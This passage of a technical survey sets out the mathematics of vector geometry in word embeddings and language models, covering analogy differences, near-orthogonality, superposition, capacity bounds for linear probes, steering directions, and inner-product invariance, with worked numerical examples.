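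The scores that Mikolov and colleagues reported are therefore weak evidence that the differences are parallel. The cosines between the differences measure this more directly, and several theories predict their values.

### Equal shifts in log-odds

Jiang and colleagues start from an idealised language in which every token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts. "King", for example, is royal and male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open, so "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. In the softmax formula, the logarithm of the odds between two tokens is a dot product,

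log( P(king | x) / P(queen | x) ) = λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)),

because the sum over the vocabulary cancels.

The premise of their Theorem 3 is that changing one concept shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other concepts are. Suppose "king" is three times as probable as "queen" in every context that leaves gender open. "Man" must then also be three times as probable as "woman" in those contexts. The vector differences "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" therefore have the same dot product, log 3 (about 1.1), with every one of these context vectors. Subtracting one difference from the other thus gives a vector at a right angle to all the context vectors. Within the space that the context vectors span, the two differences are therefore identical, and so parallel.

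The argument does not constrain the directions outside that space. A context such as "The girl grew up to be a" fixes the gender, so the ideal probability of "king" is zero and the log-odds are infinite. The theorem is also trivial if both genders are equally likely, because the log-odds and the part of each difference that the theorem covers are then zero.

The premise holds when the concepts are statistically independent. If gender depends directly on n other concepts, such as occupation, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. This space is a line when n = 0, but it can have eight dimensions when n = 3, and the differences then need not be parallel.

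### Attributes that act independently

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* derives parallel differences from a similar premise about word counts. Korchinski and colleagues describe each word by a list of two-valued attributes and assume that each attribute multiplies how often two words occur together, relative to chance, by its own factor. In the simplest case, the factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they do not, where s measures the attribute's strength. If s is 0.25 for both royalty and gender, "king" and "queen" occur together 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.94 times as often as chance predicts, and "king" and "woman" 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 times as often.

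Under this assumption, the ratio of any third word's probability of appearing near "king" to its probability of appearing near "queen" is the same as the ratio for "man" and "woman". This is only approximately true of real words. "Bee", for example, occurs much more often near "queen" than near "king", but not much more often near "woman" than near "man".

The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI table has one eigenmode per attribute and at most one additional eigenmode. A word's vector is therefore a constant vector plus or minus one fixed step for each attribute. Switching an attribute from one value to the other shifts every word's vector by the same amount in the same direction, so the analogies hold exactly, regardless of how strong each attribute is.

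Without the logarithm, the table also contains patterns for combinations of attributes. In the example with two attributes of strength 0.25, the three strongest patterns give the four vectors above, up to an overall scale. The fourth pattern, the product of royalty and gender, adds a coordinate of −0.5 for "king" and "woman" and 0.5 for "queen" and "man". "King" minus "queen" becomes (0, 0, −2, −1), "man" minus "woman" becomes (0, 0, −2, 1), and the cosine between these differences falls from 1 to 0.6. On Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

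Karkada and colleagues restate the result for the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*. If weakly correlated attributes drive the word counts, M* has this product structure, and vector addition completes analogies.

The theory also explains why analogies survived when researchers removed all direct co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells in the table, and pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of those cells, or 0.4%. The gender direction comes from how all the other words relate to male and female words, so losing these few cells hardly changes it. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on their Wikipedia table and found only a minimal loss of accuracy. In a simulation with twelve attributes, they kept a random 15% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added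 noise. The analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least twelve dimensions.

### What gradient descent adds

Contexts that fix the gender are outside the reach of the log-odds argument, but they exert the strongest pull during training. Write Δ for γ(king) − γ(queen), λ₁ for the vector of a context that fixes the gender as male, and λ₀ for one that fixes it as female. "Queen" should be impossible in the first context and "king" in the second. The dot product Δ · λ₁ should therefore go to infinity and Δ · λ₀ to minus infinity. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the training problem and give it the loss

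exp(−Δ · λ₁) + exp(Δ · λ₀).

If the context vectors stay fixed, this is a classification problem with two data points. Earlier mathematical work had shown that gradient descent on such a loss turns Δ toward the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two points by the widest possible gap. "Man" minus "woman" is trained on the same two context vectors, so it turns toward the same direction. The cosine between the two differences therefore tends to 1 (Theorem 4).

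For example, let λ₁ be (1, 0) and λ₀ be (0, −1), so the maximum-margin direction is the diagonal (1, 1). Suppose "king" minus "queen" starts at (1, −1) and "man" minus "woman" starts at (−1, 1), so the two differences point in opposite directions. Under the exponential loss, a coordinate that starts at a equals log(eᵃ + t) at time t. At time 1 the differences are (1.31, 0.31) and (0.31, 1.31), with a cosine of 0.45. At time 10 they are (2.54, 2.34) and (2.34, 2.54), with a cosine of 0.997.

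In Theorem 5, the context vectors are trained too. If all the vectors start orthogonal, with equal lengths within each group, training aligns the token differences with each other and with the context difference λ₁ − λ₀. The simplest case, with two vectors u and v and the loss exp(−u · v), shows why. Each training step adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v therefore grows and the difference u − v shrinks, so both vectors turn toward their sum. The assumption of an orthogonal start is approximately true for random vectors with many dimensions.

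Jiang and colleagues tested the whole argument on artificial data. They generated random networks of three to seven concepts, many of which depended on each other, and trained vectors to predict all the concepts from a random selection of them. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

| Number of concepts | Between token differences | Between context differences | Between token and context differences |
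|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

These average cosines are close to 1 even though the concepts were not independent, so the log-odds premise alone cannot account for them. The cosines were lower when some combinations of concepts had no token. With 12 concepts, the average fell to 0.90 for the token differences and 0.55 for the context differences. Natural language resembles this case, since most combinations of concepts have no word of their own.

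Theorems 4 and 5 cover only a subproblem of language modelling, with one concept and two contexts. Jiang and colleagues argue that this subproblem matters most for the direction of the differences, because probabilities near zero require the largest dot products. They also show that the mix of contexts affects the direction. In an example with three concepts, a model that learned only from contexts about the first two gave the second concept one direction where the first was present and another where it was absent. When the model also learned from contexts about the third concept, the second concept's differences were all parallel.

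### Why the differences may end up only partly parallel

A cosine of exactly 1 is rare in practice. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculated exactly how the cosine between "red square minus red circle" and "blue square minus blue circle" develops as a small network trains. The network's inputs are red and blue squares and circles, and it has only linear layers, which multiply and add, with no nonlinear functions between them.

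Each of the four average vectors is the sum of a common part, a shape part, a colour part and an interaction part, which depends on the combination of shape and colour. The interaction part lengthens the shape difference in one direction for red objects and in the opposite direction for blue ones. If ν is the strength of the interaction part divided by the strength of the shape part, both measured as squared lengths, the cosine is

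(1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The same rule applies to the four-coordinate word vectors. The squared gender coordinate is 1 and the squared interaction coordinate is 0.25, so ν is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6.

At the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of its value in the inputs and its value in the targets, the outputs that the network should learn to produce. The differences become exactly parallel only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. Classification labels often meet this condition. In next-token prediction, the target is a sample from a distribution, and Yang and colleagues warn that its interaction part can be substantial.

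The differences can also be more parallel partway through training than at the end. If the shape part dominates the data and the cosine starts below its final value, the cosine rises above that value and then falls back to it. With smaller initial weights, the cosine peaks closer to 1 and stays near its peak longer. If the initial weights are very small, a training run of ordinary length can therefore end while the differences still look perfectly parallel.

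More layers also make the differences more parallel, if they are more parallel in the targets than in the inputs. With a cosine of 0.2 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, the formula for deep linear networks gives a final cosine of 0.57 with one hidden layer, 0.73 with four and 0.77 with nine. Yang and colleagues trained small nonlinear image networks on pictures of coloured shapes and found the same trends for depth and initial weights.

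### Measurements in language models

Jiang and colleagues compared token differences in LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta, for 27 concepts, such as verb to past tense, small to big, and English to French. Differences for the same concept were clearly more aligned than differences for separate concepts, but much less aligned than in the simulations. The researchers also tested whether context differences match token differences. The average difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with token differences between languages than with unrelated token differences.

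A second test used pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy" in place of "weak". The average cosine between the sentence difference and the word difference was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. Matching pairs scored higher, as predicted, but 0.042 is far from the theorem's limit of 1.

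One likely reason is that ambiguous tokens such as "ring" violate the assumption that each token fixes all its concepts, so no other token differs from "ring" in exactly one concept. Jiang and colleagues add that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension, in which case a single cosine is a poor measure.

Yang and colleagues obtained a comparable figure for Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. They took 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, and 80 word pairs for each, such as "man" and "hombre". In the final layer, the average cosine between two differences for the same pair of languages was 0.207, an angle of 78 degrees. Two such differences would typically fail an analogy test that allowed the input words as answers. Yet a probe trained on half of the word pairs identified the language of the other words with 94.4% accuracy. These results are compatible because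 averaging the differences cancels much of what is specific to each word pair. If 80 differences have an average pairwise cosine of 0.207, their cosine with their average direction is about 0.47.

Some of the misalignment comes from the network's nonlinear steps. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, two common nonlinear functions can never make positively aligned differences more parallel. They also replaced the nonlinear step in Gemma's last block with a linear one. The average cosine rose for all 18 language pairs, from 0.207 to 0.242 overall, and the probes' average accuracy rose to 95.3%. These gains are modest, so most of the misalignment must have other causes.

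### Arithmetic in the subspaces of attention heads

Another cause could be that a model's activations hold much information unrelated to the analogy, such as how a word is spelled. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to filter it out using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier positions in the text. In previous work on Llama-2-7b, they had found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact tokens.

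For each type, they took the 80 strongest heads and added up the matrices that determine what each head copies. They call the sum a concept lens for the first type and a token lens for the second. They ran short texts such as "She travelled to Athens" through the model, recorded the activation at the last token, and multiplied it by one of the lenses. They then checked whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to "Beijing".

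With the concept lens, the arithmetic was right 80% of the time for capitals, about as often as the model's own answers after five examples in the prompt. With the raw activations, it was right 47% of the time. Feucht and colleagues report that the token lens worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding", with about 80% accuracy compared with about 30% for the raw activations. Keeping only the strongest 256 of a lens's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. These results suggest that the parallel differences lie in a fairly small part of the activation space, and that meaning and spelling have separate parts.

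The scores are not directly comparable with those of Mikolov and colleagues. Feucht and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, which makes the test harder, and wrong answers were often one of these words. But they searched only the words in each task instead of the entire vocabulary, which makes the test easier. The results come from one model, and the best method varied with the type of question. For comparatives and superlatives, for example, the sum of all the attention heads did at least as well as either selected group.

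Opposites are a special problem for this kind of arithmetic because taking the opposite of "possible" twice leads back to "possible", but adding the same nonzero vector twice does not lead back to the start. Feucht and colleagues therefore did not expect high scores on the "opposite" questions. Adding a negative prefix such as "im-" or "un-" could still have a consistent direction, but that direction would not represent opposites in general, because removing the prefix reverses the vector.

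It is less clear whether models use parallel differences. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2023 that late layers of GPT-2 Medium, an older model, produce a vector that, when added to the representation of "Poland", makes the model output "Warsaw". Feucht and colleagues speculate that this could be the same vector as "Athens" minus "Greece" seen through the concept lens, but they have not tested this.

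### When differences for two concepts are orthogonal

The log-odds formula also relates different concepts, such as gender and royalty. If a context leaves both open, adding only that the person is royal rules out "man" and "woman" but does not change the odds between "king" and "queen", since both are royal. Those log-odds are the dot product of the context vector with "king" minus "queen", so the change in the context vector must be orthogonal to that difference.

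Jiang and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a token difference for one concept is orthogonal to a context difference for another if the two concepts are separated, meaning that neither depends on the other in the network of concepts. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly and that every combination of concepts can occur. To conclude that the token differences for gender and royalty are orthogonal to each other, we must also assume that token and context differences for the same concept point the same way. In LLaMA-2, they are only weakly aligned.

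In the simulations, differences for separate concepts came out nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on each other. One possible reason comes from the royalty example, which doesn't require gender and royalty to be independent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the length of the vectors is another. Training makes the dot product between matching token and context differences very large, which requires long vectors, but the dot products between differences for separate concepts often have to stay small. When vectors are long, a small dot product means a cosine near zero.

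Token differences for separate concepts were also almost orthogonal in LLaMA-2. This is only weak evidence for the theorem, because LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and random vectors with that many dimensions are almost orthogonal too.

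## Why unrelated concepts come out nearly orthogonal

Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly orthogonal, so a near-right angle between the vectors for "winter" and "tax" is weak evidence that training affected the pair. Training could still matter, either by keeping more vectors nearly orthogonal than chance would or by making vectors that started out nearly orthogonal less so.

### The random baseline

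For two random unit vectors u and v in d dimensions, we can rotate the coordinate system so that u is (1, 0, …, 0). Their cosine is then the first coordinate of v. Its average is 0 because v is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average square of the first one is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

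| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of about 95% of the angles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88° to 92° |

A model's weights start out random, so its token embeddings are nearly orthogonal before training begins. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of trained open models. In many of them, the cosines were still close to zero, with a slight positive shift and a longer tail of related pairs such as "cat" and "cats". Guha suggests that models preserve near-orthogonality because it limits interference between features. But the cosines would look much the same if nothing in training pushed most pairs into alignment.

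In a second group of models, unrelated tokens had an average cosine between 0.1 and 0.9, so they were not nearly orthogonal. Nearly all of these models use one table for embeddings and unembeddings, but so do a few models in the first group, so sharing a table does not fully explain the difference.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the unembedding vectors of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and found that the squared cosine between pairs of vectors averaged roughly 1/d, where d is the vectors' dimension. They interpret this as a sign that the models pack many vectors into few dimensions, but random vectors have the same average.

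An average is also a poor guide to the closest pairs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, uses a stricter measure. It finds each vector's largest absolute cosine with any other vector, then averages these maxima. For 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the typical maximum is about 0.066, more than four standard deviations from zero. Searching a whole vocabulary for the nearest neighbour of "winter" therefore requires a higher baseline than comparing "winter" with a word chosen in advance.

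### How many directions fit

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly orthogonal to each other. It can hold many more if their cosines may be as large as some small number ε. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof. Take m vectors whose coordinates are all randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, so that each vector has length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average strays from zero, the cosine is larger than ε in absolute value with a probability of at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds ε is less than m² exp(−dε²/2). This is at most 1 as long as

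m ≤ exp(dε²/4),

so a set of that many nearly orthogonal vectors must exist.

For d = 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 vectors at ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.05 it gives only 13, far fewer than the 4,096 that can be exactly orthogonal. The exponential growth is useful only if ε is several times larger than the typical random cosine, 1/√d. At ε = 0.1, which meets this condition, doubling d to 8,192 raises the number of vectors from 28,000 to about 780 million.

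A popular illustration of this growth is wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the claim that 100 dimensions easily fit 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees, which means that no cosine may exceed 0.035. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound by Welch, according to which the largest absolute cosine among ν vectors in d dimensions is at least

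√((ν − d) / (d(ν − 1))).

In 100 dimensions, at most 113 vectors can all be within 2 degrees of a right angle to one another. Among 100,000 vectors in the same space, at least one pair must be 5.7 degrees or more away from a right angle.

A space can hold far more nearly orthogonal vectors if they are chosen carefully than if they are random. Guha used gradient descent to push up to 32,000 vectors apart in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions and fitted formulas to the results. For ε = 0.0645, the value Guha estimated for Llama 2 7B, about 277 random vectors fit into 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 40 million optimised ones. The 40 million figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and a simpler formula that also fitted the data well gives about 2 billion.

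The 32,000 token embeddings of Llama 2 7B are less orthogonal than random vectors when measured by the mean of their pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations. This value, which Guha uses as a threshold, is 0.0645 for the embeddings but would be only 0.031 for 32,000 random vectors. Guha concludes that training packs the embeddings more efficiently than chance, since 32,000 is far more than the limit of 277. But that limit requires every pair to have a cosine below 0.0645, and millions of the model's 512 million pairs are likely to exceed that threshold.

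### Superposition in a toy model

Near-orthogonal directions make room for superposition, the storage of more features than dimensions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when training produces it. Each input x is a list of n numbers, the features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

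h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the vector Wᵢ that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every column, which gives one reading per feature. The network then adds a bias b to each reading, and the function ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

This design uses the same vector to represent a feature and to read it. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the work, explains this choice by noting that Wᵀ would be the perfect decoder if the columns of W were exactly orthogonal and had length 1. The toy model thus partly assumes the near-orthogonality that it is often cited to explain.

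Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never improves the network's performance, because the added interference raises the loss at least as much as representing the additional features lowers it. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones by orthogonal vectors and did not represent the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the five vectors pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

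In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). Suppose all vectors have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. The reading is then 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two features, which the ReLU turns into zero. A small negative bias reduces the false readings of 0.31. It also lowers the reading of feature 1, but slightly longer vectors in the network make up for this.

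The pentagon fails when features that are not neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have strength 1, the readout for each is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the readout for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 even though it is absent. With each feature active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in 20% of inputs and two or more in only 2%, so the network seldom makes this error and can represent three more features. If the features were active most of the time, these errors would be frequent.

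The angles in a pentagon are far from 90 degrees because two dimensions have little room for five features. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features often formed small groups in mutually orthogonal subspaces. A feature then overlaps strongly with the others in its group, which may be just one pointing the opposite way, and not at all with features in other groups. With random vectors, every pair overlaps a little, but most pairs are nearly orthogonal in both cases.

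Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these results, and that the geometric structures seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. All features in these experiments were also equally important, equally frequent and independent of each other, unlike concepts in text. The arrangement changes when some features tend to occur together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that, in older theories of distributed representation, meaningful overlap between related features was an advantage, as was room for many unrelated ones.

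Later toy models relaxed some of these assumptions. Liu and colleagues used features of unequal frequency and a training setting that pulled all vectors toward length 1. After training, the vectors of the most frequent features overlapped almost as little as is geometrically possible and were much more evenly spread than the random vectors at the start. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that toy networks with few dimensions gave some features vectors of almost zero length, even though all features were equally common. Every feature got a vector of substantial length only above a certain number of dimensions.

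The toy model of Liu and colleagues also predicts that the size-dependent part of a language model's loss falls in proportion to 1/d. They fitted a power of d to the four model families and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This supports the idea that language models store features in superposition, but it does not show that the models' vectors are more orthogonal than random ones.

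### Interference from many active features

A single small cosine causes little interference, but a text can have many active features at once. Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions represents features by random unit vectors, and 100 features are active with strength 1. To read another feature, the model takes the dot product of that feature's vector with the sum of the 100 active vectors. The result is the sum of 100 random cosines, each with a standard deviation of 0.016. Because their signs are random, the cosines partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. The reading is therefore about 0 ± 0.16 for an inactive feature and about 1 ± 0.16 for an active one.

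With a threshold of 0.5, an inactive feature would seem active only about 0.07% of the time. But if the model stored a million features, this would still produce about 700 false positives per text, seven times the number of features that are really active.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculated how many dimensions are enough to read all the features correctly. Let m be the number of stored features, k the number of active ones, t the largest allowed error in any reading, and p the acceptable probability of failure. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, it is sufficient to have

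d ≥ (2k / t²) · ln(2m / p).

For 100 active features out of a million, an error below 0.5 and a 1% probability of failure, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. The number of dimensions grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of m, so storing more features takes few extra dimensions compared with having more of them active at once.

This guarantee applies to any one set of active features chosen independently of the directions, but not to all possible sets at once. A million random vectors will include a hundred that all have positive cosines with the feature being read. If those hundred are active together, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. With cosines of 0.016 each, the false reading would be 1.6.

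### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues worked out what it takes to rule out such cases. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* means that an activation is a sum of representation vectors,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i. *Linear accessibility* means that for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation equals zᵢ up to an error of t. Steering relies on linear representation, while linear accessibility allows the next layer of the model to read a feature in a single step.

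The two claims require different numbers of dimensions. If a decoder may use any method, earlier work on compressed sensing (recovering sparse signals from few measurements) shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for every possible set of k active features. The decoder searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that explains the activation, which a dot product cannot do. For linear accessibility, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary.

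The packing argument shows that k² log m dimensions are enough. If each feature is represented and read with its own random vector, and all cosines between different vectors are below t/k, the total error is less than k × t/k = t even when k active features all interfere in the same direction. Replacing ε with t/k in the packing formula gives d = 4k² ln(m) / t². With a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, this is about 5,500 dimensions for five active features and 22,100 for ten. For 100 active features it is 2.2 million, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own orthogonal dimension.

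The proof that nearly as many dimensions are necessary starts from an m-by-m table of the dot products between every probe vector and every representation vector. For accurate readings, the diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others small. Since all the vectors have d coordinates, the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most d. A theorem by Alon implies that such a table must have a high rank, so if d is too small, every group of about m/4k features contains a pair that interferes by more than t/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some probe vector to interfere with at least 2k features. At least k of these features interfere in the same direction, and if they are active together, the error exceeds t.

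Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe, as in a neuron, does not avoid this limit. Several layers together might, by correcting their first readings step by step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform such nonlinear decoding, and argues that language models could therefore store features more densely than linear probes or standard sparse autoencoders can detect. A model also may not need to read every feature separately. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only one linear probe per neuron, and it can have far fewer neurons than there are stored features.

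### Which vectors have to be nearly orthogonal

The interference of feature j with the reading of feature i is the dot product of the probe vector bᵢ and the representation vector aⱼ. For this interference to be small, bᵢ and aⱼ must be nearly orthogonal, but the representation vectors aᵢ and aⱼ need not be.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which have a cosine of 0.6. The probe vectors can then be (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy". Each has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's. A text with a "cat" value of 1 and a "happy" value of 0.5 has the activation (1.3, 0.4). Its dot products with the probe vectors are 1.3 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 1 for "cat" and 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 for "happy", which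 recover both values exactly.

Their Proposition 9 extends this to many features. It starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, a\* and b\*. Feature i has the representation vector cᵢ + λa\* and the probe vector cᵢ + λb\*. If λ is 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 because they share the large term 3a\*, and any two probe vectors do too because they share 3b\*. But a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. Linear probes can still read all the features, because a\* and b\* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ. The construction needs up to (1 + λ)⁴ times as many dimensions, which is 256 times for λ = 3, but the dependence on k and m stays the same.

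According to Proposition 9, a large component shared by all the vectors can produce high average cosines without making the features unreadable. The models with average embedding cosines of 0.1 to 0.9 may therefore still use superposition for their embeddings, although Guha takes these high averages as the clearest sign that they do not.

Such extreme arrangements require long vectors. Proposition 11 by Garg and colleagues covers the case where no representation or probe vector is longer than γ. Each feature's two vectors then have a cosine of at least (1 − t)/γ², and the cosine between the representation vectors of two different features is at most

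tγ² / (1 − t) + √(1 − (1 − t)² / γ⁴).

If γ is 1 and the error t approaches zero, each feature has a single direction for both purposes, and different features are orthogonal. The third part of the popular summary is then a theorem. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the error or the allowed vector length grows. With γ = 1, the limit on the cosine is 0.15 for an error of 0.01 and 0.55 for an error of 0.1. If the error is 0.01 but vectors may be 10% longer, the limit rises to 0.59.

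Other arguments for orthogonality, including the theorem by Jiang and colleagues about token and context differences, also concern one vector that represents a concept and another used to read a concept. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines what a vision model needs to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. If a probe for "red" must give the same reading for a red square and a red circle, its vector must be orthogonal to the difference between their activations. Under the paper's further assumptions, the change from one value of a concept to another is parallel to that concept's own probe vector, so the changes for different concepts are also orthogonal. This would be a reason besides chance for concepts to be orthogonal, but only for concepts that the model has to recognise in any combination.

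### Orthogonal directions and independent behaviour

Researchers often assume that orthogonal directions control independent properties. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* states that two features can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal. Within a single layer, if directions r and v are orthogonal, removing the v component from an activation does not change the activation's dot product with r.

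Later layers can break this independence, even when the two vectors are exactly orthogonal. Suppose r is (1, 0), v is (0, 1) and the activation is (2, 3), and the next layer adds the v component to the r component. The r component becomes 2 + 3 = 5. If we remove the v component before that layer, the r component stays at 2.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction related to refusing requests from a difference between average activations in chat models, and trained another direction to be exactly orthogonal to it. They then removed one direction while the model processed 128 prompts, and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. Removing either direction shrank the other's cosine with the activations in the later layers.

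They therefore proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They added this requirement when training the directions and found a pair in Gemma 2 2B that barely affected each other. Such independence is possible, but testing for it requires intervening in the model, because the angle alone does not establish it.

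Orthogonality does not imply statistical independence, as *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves. Suppose that activations are spread evenly over the unit sphere and that two probes read the first and second coordinates. The probe vectors are orthogonal, but the squared coordinates of each activation add up to 1, so if the first reading is close to 1, the second must be close to 0. Probe vectors that are not orthogonal can also give statistically independent readings for some distributions of activations.

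There is also some evidence that vectors pointing in very different directions can have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. One was the average difference between activations for contrasting prompts, and the other was the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but texts written under either vector scored similarly on the traits. However, the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The negative cosines also mean little, because the sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary.

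Some methods impose orthogonality, so the right angles they produce are not findings about the model. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* splits a concept's direction into a part that is the same in all settings and a part specific to each setting, and makes the two exactly orthogonal so that the split is unique. The paper calls this an idealisation and does not claim that the true directions are orthogonal. Other researchers have made directions more orthogonal to reduce the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that this works but suspect it distorts concepts whose overlap reflects a real relation in meaning.

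## How the choice of inner product changes the angles

A language model uses the unembeddings of "king" and "queen" only in dot products with the context vector, and never takes their dot product with each other. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if the cosines between their unembeddings are very different.

### Same predictions, different angles

Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "king" and (0, 1) for "queen", and the context vector is (1, 2). Its dot products with the two unembeddings are 1 and 2. A shear matrix A moves every unembedding (x, y) to (x + y, y). "King" stays at (1, 0) and "queen" moves to (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. Multiplying the context vectors by the inverse transpose of A, which moves (x, y) to (x, y − x), compensates for the shear. The context vector becomes (1, 1), and its dot products with the new unembeddings are still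 1 and 2.

Any invertible matrix works in the same way. For example, the matrix that maps (x, y) to (x − y, 0.1y) moves "queen" to (−1, 0.1), which gives a cosine of −0.995 with "king". The matching context vector is (1, 30), and the dot products are again 1 and 2. Adding a constant vector to every unembedding also changes the angles. Adding (3, 3) to the original vectors moves "king" to (4, 3) and "queen" to (3, 4), which gives a cosine of 0.96. The dot products with the original context vector rise to 10 and 11, but the softmax depends only on their difference, which is still 1.

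Park and colleagues combine both freedoms in one formula:

g(y) = Aγ(y) + β, l(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose and β is any constant vector. The new vectors g and l give the same probabilities as γ and λ for every text.

Parallel differences stay parallel under all these changes. If "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman", the two differences are still equal after multiplication by A, and β cancels in the subtraction. A cosine of exactly 1 or −1 between two difference vectors is therefore the same in every equivalent version of the model, but any cosine in between can change. This fits a 2024 theorem, described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), that under certain conditions linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. No such result guarantees that a right angle between the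 differences for gender and royalty stays a right angle.

### What could favour the ordinary inner product

An inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, is a rule for multiplying two vectors that also defines lengths and angles. Nothing in the loss favors the dot product over other inner products, but the training procedure might.

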